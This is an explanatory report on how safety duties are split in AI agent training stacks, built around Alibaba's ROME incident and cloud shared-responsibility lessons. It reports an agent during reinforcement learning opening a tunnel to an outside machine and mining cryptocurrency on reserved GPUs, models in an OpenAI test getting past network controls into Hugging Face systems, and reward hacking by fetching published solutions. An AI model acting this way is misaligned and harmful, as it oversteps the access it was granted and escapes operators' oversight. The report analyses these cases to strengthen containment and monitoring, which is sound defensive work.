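# Dividing safety responsibility among environment builders, framework maintainers and model developers in agent training

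## The parts of an agent training stack and who makes them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, runs code or uses a browser, then reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training updates the model to make successful approaches more likely. The agent training stack is the software and services this requires, including the tasks, the computers on which the agent acts, the program that runs the training, and the model itself. These parts often come from several organisations, some of which never deal with one another.

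The division matters for safety because agents sometimes do things in training and testing that nobody intended, and the stack has to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, models in an internal test at the company in July 2026 got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Who could have prevented such an incident depends on who controlled each part of the stack.

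### One coding task, from package to update

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Their first example of what labs buy is an ordinary task, fixing a bug in an existing program.

The environment builder starts with a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. The builder picks a version that fails some of the project's own tests, writes an instruction to fix the bug, and adds the operating system and tools the agent will need, along with a grader, the program that scores the result. Together these make up the environment, which is often shipped as a container, a package that any suitable machine can use to recreate the same system. The term "environment" is used loosely. Coding environments commonly hold a single task, while an imitation of a spreadsheet program may support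 hundreds. The builder can see and change everything inside the environment, but may know very little about the machines and networks around it once it has gone to a customer.

An RL framework then starts perhaps 64 or 128 attempts at fixing this one bug. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's agent ROME, divides the work into three stages: rollout, reward and training. During rollout, the model issues an action, such as a command to open a file, and the environment returns an observation, such as the file's contents. This repeats until the attempt ends, and the framework records the whole exchange. The framework maintainer publishes the code and chooses the default settings, but the maintainer of a public framework usually doesn't see the runs that other people start with it. The model developer's engineers see the run, choose its environments, and can override any defaults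 they know about.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that is usually a walled-off portion of a larger machine. If the agent deletes the wrong files or crashes the system, the damage stays inside the sandbox. A sandbox also needs an egress control, a rule that limits which outside addresses it may contact, from none to the entire internet. Whoever operates the sandbox sets this rule and can watch the traffic. In Alibaba's system, a small intermediary program enforces a separate network policy for each sandbox. The system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so no person is watching each agent as it works.

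Coding tasks make the network rule hard to apply. Most software depends on packages that other people have published, and programmers normally download these from the internet, but opening internet access for this purpose gives the agent access to much more than packages. Operators usually provide a package mirror instead, an internal service that supplies packages so that the sandbox doesn't need to connect to the internet. The mirror generally has to fetch new packages from outside, however, so it connects to both the sandbox and the outside network and becomes part of the barrier between them. OpenAI's test environment included a service of this kind, an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI controlled how that copy ran and what could reach it, while JFrog controlled the code.

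When the agent finishes, the grader runs the project's tests and returns a score. For tasks without such clear answers, a second language model may grade the work against a list of criteria. The builder wrote the grader, but it runs on the customer's side, so the builder may never see the scores. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important mark of quality is resistance to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. One of their examples is a model that searches for the published solution. An open network connection can therefore compromise the training signal as well as the run's security, so a model developer has reason to care about outbound network access even if it isn't worried about what its agents might do.

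In the last stage, the framework collects the scores and updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Algorithms such as GRPO do this by comparing attempts at the same task. If 2 of 64 attempts pass, the update favours whatever the model did in those two. If all 64 fail, the comparison gives no basis for favouring any of them. Because the update depends on the score, an attempt that reached the right answer by a forbidden route is reinforced as much as one that followed the rules, unless the grader or a monitor catches it. The rollout stage then runs again with the new weights. The model developer holds the weights and the records and can end the run.

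### The sandbox operator and the suppliers behind it

In the coding task, two other roles share responsibility with the environment builder, framework maintainer and model developer. One is the sandbox operator, who decided what the sandbox could reach. The operator might be the model developer, the environment builder or a hosting company that rents out sandboxes. The other is the supplier of a supporting service such as the package mirror, whose code may be all that separates an agent from the internet.

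An environment's builder and operator are sometimes different organizations. Researchers at four institutions, including UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute, designed ExploitGym, the set of 898 security tasks that OpenAI was running in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped run it on their models. For the July test, OpenAI used its own sandbox and controlled the network rules.

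At the other extreme, a single organisation can fill nearly every role. *Let It Flow* describes a framework, a sandbox manager, the software that steers the agent and a model, all built by one team. The roles are still worth distinguishing, because the team designed the sandbox manager to work with any RL framework. An outside group that adopts only the sandbox manager becomes a sandbox operator and has to write its own network policies.

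### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Model developers make many environments themselves. Barber and Denain report that they do this to avoid paying vendors' margins, to keep their training priorities secret, and to use their own expertise in fields they know best, especially AI research. One founder told them there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Barber and Denain think business software makers that partner with model developers probably help build environments or tasks too. One such partner is Benchling, which sells software to biologists and has a partnership with Anthropic.

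The rest comes from vendors, whose business has grown quickly. Some are young specialists. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn real jobs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one that builds simulated workplaces. Others, such as Surge, Turing and Mercor, are data firms that used to sell human-labelled examples. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) lists Scale AI among the companies that now build specialised training data directly with the labs. Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The vendor AfterQuery was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion by September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (钛媒体, 2026), a Chinese account of the industry.

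Some environments are free. Hugging Face's *Environments* is a catalogue of packages from the open-source project OpenEnv, covering subjects from Atari games to traffic control. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers share environments, and it also helps customers train agents. Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect discuss this work in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. A hub like this is a distributor. It can refuse or label a package, but it does not necessarily run the sandbox where someone later opens it.

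Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, with rare ones at $20,000. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much, which gives vendors and customers good reason to settle for non-exclusive sales. A defect in one vendor's environment can therefore reach several labs.

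How large the whole market is remains unclear. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at the order of tens of millions of dollars a year, and still ranks it as the largest buyer. The two figures measure different things, one a plan and the other a set of contracts signed in 2025 that were already growing, but they are at least a factor of ten apart. (Wing is also an investor in this market and has no obvious motive to guess low.)

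Vendors' reported revenues don't show how much labs spend on training environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. That sum covers all of Mercor's data and evaluation work, with no separate figure for environments. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but it doesn't give a separate figure for environments either. These figures are consistent with total spending on environments of anywhere from a few hundred million to several billion dollars a year.

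These numbers are uncertain, but they still matter for dividing responsibility. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a billion dollars would buy between half a million and five million tasks, which is more than any buyer will have an engineer read.

### Why tests belong with training

Testing an agent can use the same environment, sandbox and grader as training it. The main difference is that a test records the score instead of using it to update the weights. Barber and Denain list benchmarking as one of the three main uses of the environments that labs buy, alongside RL and collecting good attempts as examples to imitate, although one vendor's employee guessed that requests for RL were 10 to 20 times as common. Alibaba's sandbox manager supports both training and evaluation, and it runs well-known benchmarks through the same interface that the training framework uses.

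Some suppliers also serve both training and evaluation. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company whose environments both train and test agents. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive says the same teams of experts build both evaluations and RL environments. Tasks are shared too. Prime Intellect has paid outside developers to turn prominent benchmarks into environments for its hub. A wrong network setting in such shared infrastructure will affect both training and evaluation.

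Tests rely more on the sandbox in one respect, because a developer may switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse in order to measure what it can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI did this with some safeguards in July 2026. The sandbox then has to contain a model that can do more harm, with fewer other protections in place. Tests also involve another party, the evaluation partner, which is an outside organisation that builds or runs tests of a developer's model and may operate the sandboxes for them.

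### Preventing, verifying and stopping

"Responsible for security" is too vague to divide among so many parties. OpenAI's technical report separates prevention, detection and mitigation, and recommends that the controls for each be independent of the others. Its plan of action adds regular automated security testing. These recommendations imply three kinds of duty, and the coding task illustrates what each requires.

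- **To prevent** a failure is to arrange things beforehand so that it cannot easily happen. Before the first attempt, the sandbox operator blocks every outside address and leaves only the package mirror within reach. This takes control over the setting.
- **To verify** is to check that the prevention works. Somebody tries, from inside a sandbox like the agent's, to contact an address that should be closed, and tries again after every change to the system. Reading the configuration file is a weaker check, since the machine may not be applying it. Verification takes access to the running system, or trustworthy evidence from someone who has it.
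- **To detect and stop** is to notice a failure in progress and end it. Somebody, or some monitoring program, watches the traffic and the agent's commands during the run. This takes a live view and the authority to halt the work.

A party may be able to perform one of these duties but not another. An environment vendor writes the grader, so it can prevent a broken one, but it usually cannot verify the customer's network or stop the customer's run. When Barber and Denain asked one founder what customers did with the company's environments, the founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer".

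Buyers have begun to check some of the data they receive. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data vendors, reports that model companies now run ablations, training with and without a purchased batch and comparing the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data prove to be a mess. An ablation can show whether a batch of tasks improves the model, but it doesn't test whether the sandbox around those tasks is closed, so a batch could pass even if its sandbox allowed unrestricted network access.

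## Alibaba's ROME agent and the firewall that caught it

*Let It Flow*, which Alibaba's team announced on 1 January 2026, is mostly about how to train a coding agent. A subsection on training data also describes an agent that, without being asked, probed Alibaba's internal network, opened a connection to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency. The training stack had a component meant to control outbound traffic, but a firewall outside the stack raised the alarm. One team had built almost all of the stack, so contracts and vendor relationships don't complicate the question of which control failed.

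### The three programs and what connects them

The team calls its stack the Agentic Learning Ecosystem. Its RL framework, ROLL, runs on Ray, a general system for spreading work across many machines. Its sandbox manager, ROCK, creates sandboxes, tracks their condition and shuts them down. Its agent framework, iFlow CLI, is the software that steers a model through a task. It assembles the text that the model reads at each step, offers it tools and runs the ones it picks. The team used this stack to train ROME, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

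ROLL uses a few commands to work with an environment in ROCK. "Make" creates the environment, "reset" returns it to its starting state, "step" passes in the agent's action and returns the result, and "close" ends it. An engineer or a program can use a separate interface to start a sandbox, check its health and resource use, save its state or stop it.

The agent's requests to the model also go through ROCK. A service there intercepts each request as it leaves the sandbox, with the full history of the attempt attached, and forwards it to the copy of the model that ROLL is training. Every decision the agent makes therefore passes through this one service. The team wanted ROME to train under the same conditions it would meet in use, so they let iFlow CLI assemble the model's input during both training and use.

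Another part of ROCK, a small proxy called the Rocklet, handles outbound network traffic. The team says it enforces separate egress policies for each sandbox. But the options the team lists for starting a sandbox are its system image, its resources and whether the caller waits for it to start, with no option for network rules. The worked example in Alibaba's *ROCK*, the public guide that comes with the software, sets an image, an amount of memory and a number of processors, but no network rules. Somebody must have set ROME's network rules in some other way, or accepted a default. The team does not say who did this or what the rules were.

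### The alerts and the investigation

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers, and the team met urgently. The violations included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security incident and suspected misconfigured egress controls or an outside intruder.

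The violations then recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system records and the records of RL attempts, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those attempts showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

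In the instance the team found most striking, the agent set up and used a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel can let an outsider bypass rules on incoming traffic. The team also found that GPUs it had reserved for its own work were mining cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither activity was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

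The team's explanation is that these were "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools under RL. "Instrumental" usually describes something an agent does as a means to another goal, such as gathering resources. The reward that the team describes gives little support for that reading. An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all of the task's tests. The training algorithm divides an attempt into chunks, each typically ending in a tool call, and weights each chunk by

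G = γ^d × R

where R is the final reward, d is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ were 0.9, an action ten chunks before the end of a successful attempt would get about 35% of the full credit. Mining neither raises nor lowers R, so if an agent mined for a while and then fixed the bug, the update would favour both. The reward could therefore keep such behaviour going once it had appeared. It doesn't explain why it appeared. (This also assumes that the team was already using this algorithm when the alerts began, which it does not specify.)

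Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, explains ROME's behaviour by saying it apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The team reported no such reasoning.

### How sure is it that the agent did this?

An unrelated intruder is unlikely, because the intruder would have had to strike repeatedly while particular attempts were running code, and an intrusion would still not explain the logs.

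The agent may also have run code whose effects it had not chosen, which is harder to rule out. The team drew its tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. A repository, or a package it depends on, can contain a hidden miner, and an agent that installed or ran it would leave much the same trace of a tool call followed by suspicious traffic. The team considers this route realistic, since it later planted malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in training tasks to teach the model to handle them. Hidden code explains the tunnel less well, because the team wrote that the agent both set up the tunnel and used it.

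The team's answer to such doubts is in effect its reading of the model logs, which it did not publish. It also did not say how many attempts were involved or identify the outside machine. It would help to know which account received the mining proceeds, because an account already tied to a criminal group would strongly suggest planted code. On the published evidence, the agent very probably started the traffic, but it is less certain that it did so on its own initiative, particularly for the mining.

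It is also unclear which model the agent was running. The passage about the incident refers only to "the agent". It first describes collecting attempts, which the team also did with other models, including Claude and a large Qwen coding model, and then places the behaviour in RL. The RL records suggest a model in training, probably an early version of ROME, since the team used what it had learned to prepare data for ROME's later training. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) identified the agent as ROME without noting this uncertainty, as did an entry in the OECD's international incident database, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). Both rely on the team's own account, so neither is independent confirmation. The OECD entry labels its summary as AI-generated, and its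 explanation of why the event counts as an incident begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot.

Some headlines also described an escape, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The team wrote that the behaviour went "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox", but it also called the boundary that the agent violated "assumed". If the network rules left a route open, using it was not a breakout. Similarly, the agent's use of the GPUs would be an escape only if its code reached a machine outside the sandbox. The sandbox may instead have had permission to use them, and the team's account fits both possibilities.

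### What each part could have done

Language-model agents built most of the environments. One drafted tasks from public code and forum posts, another turned the drafts into runnable environments with tests, and another reviewed the results. The reviewer checked whether a task matched its description, whether the tests covered the requirements and whether a faulty solution could pass. The team doesn't mention checking what network access a task needed. But when it cut about 60,000 candidate tasks to some 2,000 for RL, mainly by difficulty, it also dropped tasks that relied on unstable outside services, because these made the scores unreliable. Since the pipeline could identify those tasks, it could also have labelled each remaining task with the addresses it needed, often none, and passed the label to whoever set the rules in ROCK.

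iFlow CLI was closer to the action, since it handles each tool call before anything runs. It supports checks before and after a call, and the team mentions the interception of destructive commands as one use for them. A check at this point could have held back a suspicious command or alerted somebody. It would have missed some, though, because a harmless-looking command can start a program that does something else. The team doesn't explain whether these checks were on during training or what they looked for. The service that forwards requests to the model would have been another good place for a monitor, since it receives the whole history of each attempt. As the team describes it, it only forwards them.

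ROCK could have prevented most of the harm. With every outside address closed except those a task needed, neither the tunnel nor the mining traffic would have got through, whatever the agent was trying to do. Since the traffic did get out, at least one of the following must be true:

- The network rules allowed it. This would be a boundary misconfiguration, a wrong or missing setting at the point where one party's duty ends and another's begins. Whoever set the rules would have to correct it.
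- The rules were right but the Rocklet did not enforce them. ROCK would then have a defect for its maintainers to repair, and every other user of the same version would have it too. (Some of the code may not even have started with Alibaba. The guide credits an outside project, SWE-ReX, as the main basis of the Rocklet.)
- The traffic took a path that avoided the Rocklet. The fault would then lie in the network around the sandboxes, which the operators of the training servers control.

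The team does not say which it was. It first suspected misconfigured egress controls and then blamed the agent, as though the second explanation replaced the first. Both can be true, since the agent's tool calls explain where the traffic came from, and a missing or wrong rule may well explain why it got out. The published account does not rule out the team's first suspicion.

ROCK might also have detected the mining. It can report how much computing power each sandbox uses, and mining uses a lot. This would have helped only if the mining ran inside a sandbox and somebody had set a usage limit that triggered an alarm. The team mentions no such limit.

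ROLL had no control over the network, but it selected the attempts the model learned from. The team had already programmed it to discard attempts with unreliable scores, for instance after a tool failed or the agent repeatedly made illegal tool calls, and to start replacements at once. A firewall alert could have been another reason to discard an attempt. This wouldn't have stopped any traffic, but it would have kept the update from reinforcing what the agent did. The violations recurred over several runs before the team traced them, so some of the offending attempts may already have shaped the model, though the team doesn't say whether they did.

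The firewall worked from traffic alone and needed no access to prompts, rewards or models. Its independence was a great advantage, because a mistake in ROCK's settings could not switch it off. It would also have raised the same alerts if a human intruder had sent the traffic. OpenAI recommended this separation between prevention and detection after its own incident later in 2026.

However, the agent used the tunnel, so the firewall blocked that connection too late or not at all. Its alerts also did not identify the attempt responsible, so the team had to match timestamps. If ROCK had tagged each sandbox's traffic with its attempt number, the first alert could have led straight to the agent's log, and somebody could have stopped the run that morning.

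It was also somewhat lucky that the agent mined cryptocurrency. Criminals often use stolen computers for mining, so security products commonly look for it. An agent that fetched a published solution from a code-sharing site would produce traffic much like any programmer's, and a general-purpose firewall would be unlikely to flag it. Detection from outside the stack works best for misbehaviour that resembles ordinary crime. To catch reward hacking over an open connection, somebody has to know that the task didn't need one.

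Alibaba was also well placed to act on the alert, because the same corporate group ran the cloud and the training. If a smaller developer rented its machines, the response to an alert would depend on how the developer and its provider had divided security duties, including who reads the alerts and who can halt the job.

### A remedy in the training data

After tracing the traffic, the team reviewed the logs of its entire dataset and sorted the problems it found into three categories. "Safety and security" covers harmful actions and vulnerability to malicious inputs. "Controllability" covers keeping to the limits people set. "Trustworthiness" covers honest and traceable behaviour. The team ran a statistical analysis of these problems but published no figures from it.

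The team then made training data to match. It collected, bought and synthesised examples of security problems, and a purpose-built system inserted them into otherwise normal tasks. In one example, the task subtly pushes an agent editing code towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The traps could be in the instructions, the repository files or the tool descriptions. For each task, the team produced a demonstration that avoided the trap, to use in imitation training and RL. It hoped the model would learn to choose the safe path when a task hid a danger, and it called for further work on the subject.

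Oramas reported a second remedy, "hardened sandbox environments". The team's account of its response does not include this or any other change to ROCK, the network rules or the servers. Alibaba may well have tightened them privately, but the published remedy consists of data.

How well the data worked is unknown. The team reported detailed scores for ROME on tool use, general agent tasks and command-line work, but none of these evaluations measured how often the model still crossed a boundary. The simplest test would have been to compare the rate of firewall alerts before and after the new training, and the team had already collected the earlier alerts.

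The remedy also doesn't quite match the team's diagnosis. Most of the traps imitate an attacker or a planted temptation, but the team maintains that the original behaviour arose without any prompting. If so, training a model to resist bait addresses a somewhat different problem. If a malicious file in some repository did set off the mining, the training data suit the problem much better, but the behaviour was less spontaneous than the team believed. The controllability examples partly address this mismatch, since an agent that keeps to its limits will do so with or without bait.

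Training the model to be cautious is still worthwhile. ROME is open, so other people run it in sandboxes that Alibaba has never seen, where it keeps any caution it has learned. Network rules also can't prevent damage inside the sandbox, such as the agent deleting files it was supposed to repair.

The safety data is a poor substitute for a closed network, though, because even a low rate of unauthorised connections adds up over many attempts. Suppose ROLL makes 64 attempts at each of 2,000 tasks, or 128,000 attempts in one pass. If the safety data reduced unauthorised connections to one in 10,000 attempts, which would be a very good result, there would still be about 13 per pass. A working block on outside addresses would stop them all. It would also be in place from the first attempt, before the model has learned anything about safety, and would still work for the next model, which has to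 learn it all again. An engineer can check the block in seconds, while no comparably quick test can establish that a model will never try to connect.

### What outside users of ROCK learn from its documentation

ROCK is free software. Outside groups that adopt it and write their own network rules would benefit from knowing that the original operator's sandboxes had let traffic out.

The public guide doesn't mention it. Its news section presents *Let It Flow* as the introduction of a new ecosystem, an open model and a new algorithm. On the page for release 1.5.0, Alibaba writes that the Rocklet "supports external internet service access". The guide doesn't mention egress policies, which *Let It Flow* describes as part of the Rocklet's job. For one installation method, Alibaba tells users to make sure the sandbox has network access so that it can install what it needs, but doesn't tell them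 to close that access afterwards. The project's introductory page, *Overview*, explains how ROCK helps engineers who design algorithms and engineers who build applications, but has no advice for whoever operates the sandboxes.

According to the guide, version 1.3.0, released on 3 March 2026, added support for Kata, which runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine. This makes it harder for code to get from a sandbox into the machine underneath, which would matter if the agent reached the GPUs that way. Kata does not by itself limit which addresses a sandbox may contact.

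Alibaba Cloud gives more explicit advice in *Agent Sandbox network planning and scaling*, a guide to its commercial product for running agents. The guide classes sandboxes as untrusted and recommends giving them a dedicated security group (a set of network rules enforced by the cloud) as a fallback. In May 2026 the product gained finer control over outbound traffic, including rules based on domain names, according to the *ACS 2026 release notes* (2026). These measures address the weakness that the ROME incident exposed, but they belong to a different product and don't show that the ROME team changed its own stack.

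OpenSandbox, another of the company's sandbox projects, documents a separate component for egress control. The example in its documentation blocks every outside address except Bing's, which is safer than blocking only listed addresses, and then shows the user how to test the result from inside the sandbox. The instructions wrongly tell the user to expect a connection to Google to succeed, although the example's own rules would block it. The error is harmless because the sandbox is more closed than the user expects, and anyone who runs the test will notice the mistake.

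## What cloud computing learned about split security duties

A developer that rents its machines already splits security duties with a cloud provider. Cloud companies have published such splits for more than a decade under the name "shared responsibility model", and their customers' mistakes in that time show how well the splits work. In several cases, figures are available from before and after a provider changed a setting.

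### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security duties between itself and its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and networks, and the software that runs its services. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever they put there and how they set it up.

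How a cloud provider and its customer divide security duties depends on the product. With EC2, customers rent whole machines. AWS maintains the physical computer and the software that divides it among customers, while the customer updates the operating system, maintains its own programs and configures the security group, a firewall that AWS supplies. With S3, which stores files, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides who may read which files and whether to encrypt them. With finished software, such as a webmail service, the provider runs the application as well.

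| Duty | Rented machine | Managed storage | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Who may log in or read the data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The bottom row never changes hands, and it is where most of the trouble described below began.

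AWS calls some controls "shared", meaning that each side does its own version of the same job. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, and customers patch their own operating systems. AWS also gives customers compliance documents for evaluating its controls, but it does not promise to check theirs.

"Shared responsibility" means something rather different in international law. *Mapping of the system of software-related emissions and shared responsibilities* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Nollkaemper, who uses the term when several actors contribute to "a single harmful outcome" and more than one of them is legally responsible for it. This approach traces responsibility back from the harm to everyone who contributed, whereas the cloud model assigns each part of a system to an owner in advance. If a harm required both a customer's mistake and a provider's awkward design, the legal sense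 covers both parties, while the cloud model tends to assign all the responsibility to the customer.

Microsoft and Google publish divisions of security duties similar to AWS's. According to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025), all three companies leave the customer responsible for its data, access control, security settings and legal compliance. AWS adds that customers may outsource some duties to a partner firm, but its diagram shows only two parties.

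Published explanations of the shared responsibility model can get it wrong. Educative's tutorial *What is the AWS shared responsibility model?* reverses the duties, assigning security "within" the cloud to AWS and security "of" the cloud to the customer. *SecGenAI* (2024), a paper on securing AI applications in Australia, appears to swap two columns in its comparison of providers, crediting Microsoft with a Google proposal and Google with a Microsoft one. Two errors don't establish how many customers misunderstand the division, and customers' actual settings are better evidence of whether they carry out their part.

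### How often the customer's half goes wrong

Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, measured how many S3 buckets were open to strangers. No public list of buckets exists, so they generated millions of plausible names, looked for links to S3 on a million popular websites, and consulted records of internet address lookups. Between February and June 2018 this turned up 240,461 real buckets. For each one, the team's software checked whether an outsider could list the files, read them or add new ones. (To test for writing, it tried to upload a text file that explained the problem to the owner.)

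Outsiders could list the files in 14.20% of the buckets, read at least some of them in 11.43%, and write to 2.74%. Judging by file names, 249 of the readable buckets held copies of databases. Outsiders could also have tampered with 191 websites through the buckets those sites relied on.

New S3 buckets have always been private, so somebody, or some tool acting for them, had to open each of the 34,145 buckets whose files were public. An open bucket isn't always a mistake, since many websites keep their pictures in one, but the safe default was evidently not enough by itself.

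The provider's wording may have contributed. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* points out that AWS has a group called "Authenticated User" that includes anyone with an AWS account, even a free one. Customers could easily take it to mean their own company's staff. But this was probably a minor cause. Continella and colleagues could read the permission lists of 13,046 buckets, and only 1,647 of those granted anything to that group, perhaps because AWS's web console didn't readily offer it.

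The team couldn't warn the owners directly, because a bucket's name doesn't identify its owner, so it told AWS, which warned them. AWS had already emailed the owners of public buckets in July 2017, months before the scan began, and a year later AUSCERT (2018), an Australian security response team, passed on another request from Amazon that customers check their buckets. Only AWS could reach every owner, but the owners still had to fix their buckets themselves.

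*Stratosphere* (Cable, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier studies had underestimated the problem because they concentrated on bucket names that are easy to guess. Its system learned from the names people actually use. It found 2.7 times as many public buckets as the earlier techniques, and 5.8 times as many that gave outsiders full write and delete access. These multiples compare the number of buckets each method found, so the share of writable buckets was not necessarily 5.8 times higher.

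Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, can see its customers' settings without guessing bucket names. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that only 1.48% of S3 buckets were public. The drop from 14% doesn't measure progress since 2018, because the earlier study favoured buckets that were easy to find, and companies that pay for security monitoring are probably more careful than most. Not all public buckets are dangerous, either. A 2025 study by the security firm Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. Multiplying the two rates gives about one bucket in 750 that is both public and sensitive, but this is only a rough guess because the samples differ.

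Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across large numbers of machines, is closer to the infrastructure used for agent training. Datadog found that almost half of the clusters on Amazon's managed service exposed their control interface to the internet, as did 41% on Microsoft's and two thirds on Google's. An outsider would still need credentials to use the interface. More than a quarter of Amazon's clusters also kept no audit log, because the log is off unless the customer turns it on. ROME's developers could hardly have traced the firewall's alerts to particular attempts without records of their own.

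Responsibility becomes harder to trace when customers build on components made by others. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports 1,748 working credentials for cloud, payment and other services exposed across 9,804 websites. Some were in third-party code, but often the website's own developers had caused the exposure by misconfiguring that code. Suppliers' components can also introduce vulnerabilities. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) examined ready-made components on five platforms and found that about 62% of those from Docker included the file-transfer program curl, which was associated with 25 critical vulnerabilities. Developers who reuse such a component have to keep it patched even though they did not choose its contents. A lab that downloads an environment from a public hub is in much the same position.

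### Capital One and the provider's design

In March 2019 a former AWS employee stole data that the American bank Capital One kept on AWS. The theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Banking Dive. The data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to Fortune (2020). Capital One learned of the theft from a user of the code-sharing site GitHub who had seen the thief's post about it there, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*.

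Capital One had misconfigured a firewall that was supposed to protect its web applications, and had given that firewall far too many permissions. The firewall could list and read the files in any of the bank's buckets (Krebs on Security, 2019). Under AWS's model, Capital One was responsible for both settings.

The *Consent Order* (2020) from the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), traces the failure further back, to about 2015, when the bank moved to the cloud without an effective process for assessing the risks. The OCC found that some network controls were inadequate, that internal audit missed many weaknesses, and that the bank didn't deal effectively with alerts. Prevention, verification and detection had therefore all failed on the customer's side. It also found that the board failed to hold managers to account for some of the concerns that audit did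 raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

The OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million. The Federal Reserve (2020) ordered its parent company to improve its risk management but did not fine it. The OCC also required the bank to list every control in its cloud environment, test the controls according to risk, and either repair each gap or have someone formally accept it. The last requirement is useful because it makes someone responsible for every gap.

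The regulators' orders concerned only the bank, but AWS's design had also mattered. Each EC2 machine has a metadata service, which gives programs on that machine temporary credentials so that developers don't have to store passwords in their code. In 2019 the service did little to confirm where a request had come from, so its safety depended on the customer's firewall. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the weakness. CIO Dive reports that the senators said Google and Microsoft already had mandatory protections. American Banker describes an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon about the weakness.

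Amazon replied that the weakness was only one of many steps after the intruder was already inside, and that other methods could have replaced it, according to PubKGroup. This is partly convincing. With narrower permissions, the firewall's credentials would have opened very little, however the intruder got them. But prosecutors alleged that the same person had breached data belonging to about 30 other companies, and Clarip, a privacy software firm, writes that the intruder allegedly scanned cloud customers for one specific firewall error. If dozens of customers make the same mistake, the product probably makes it easy. (AWS has over a million customers, so most of them avoided it or were never found.)

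In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to open a session and obtain a secret token before requesting credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls* lists misconfigured firewalls among the weaknesses this protects against. AWS didn't mention Capital One, and it maintained that the old version was "fully secure". It also left the old version switched on, so customers that wanted the full benefit had to turn it off themselves.

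### What changed when the defaults changed

By September 2022, almost three years after the release and two years after the $80 million fine, only 7% of EC2 machines required the new version, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2023. Fear of breaking something doesn't fully explain this, because in October 2023, 73% of machines had used only the new version for two weeks. Owners could have disabled the old version on most machines without noticing any difference.

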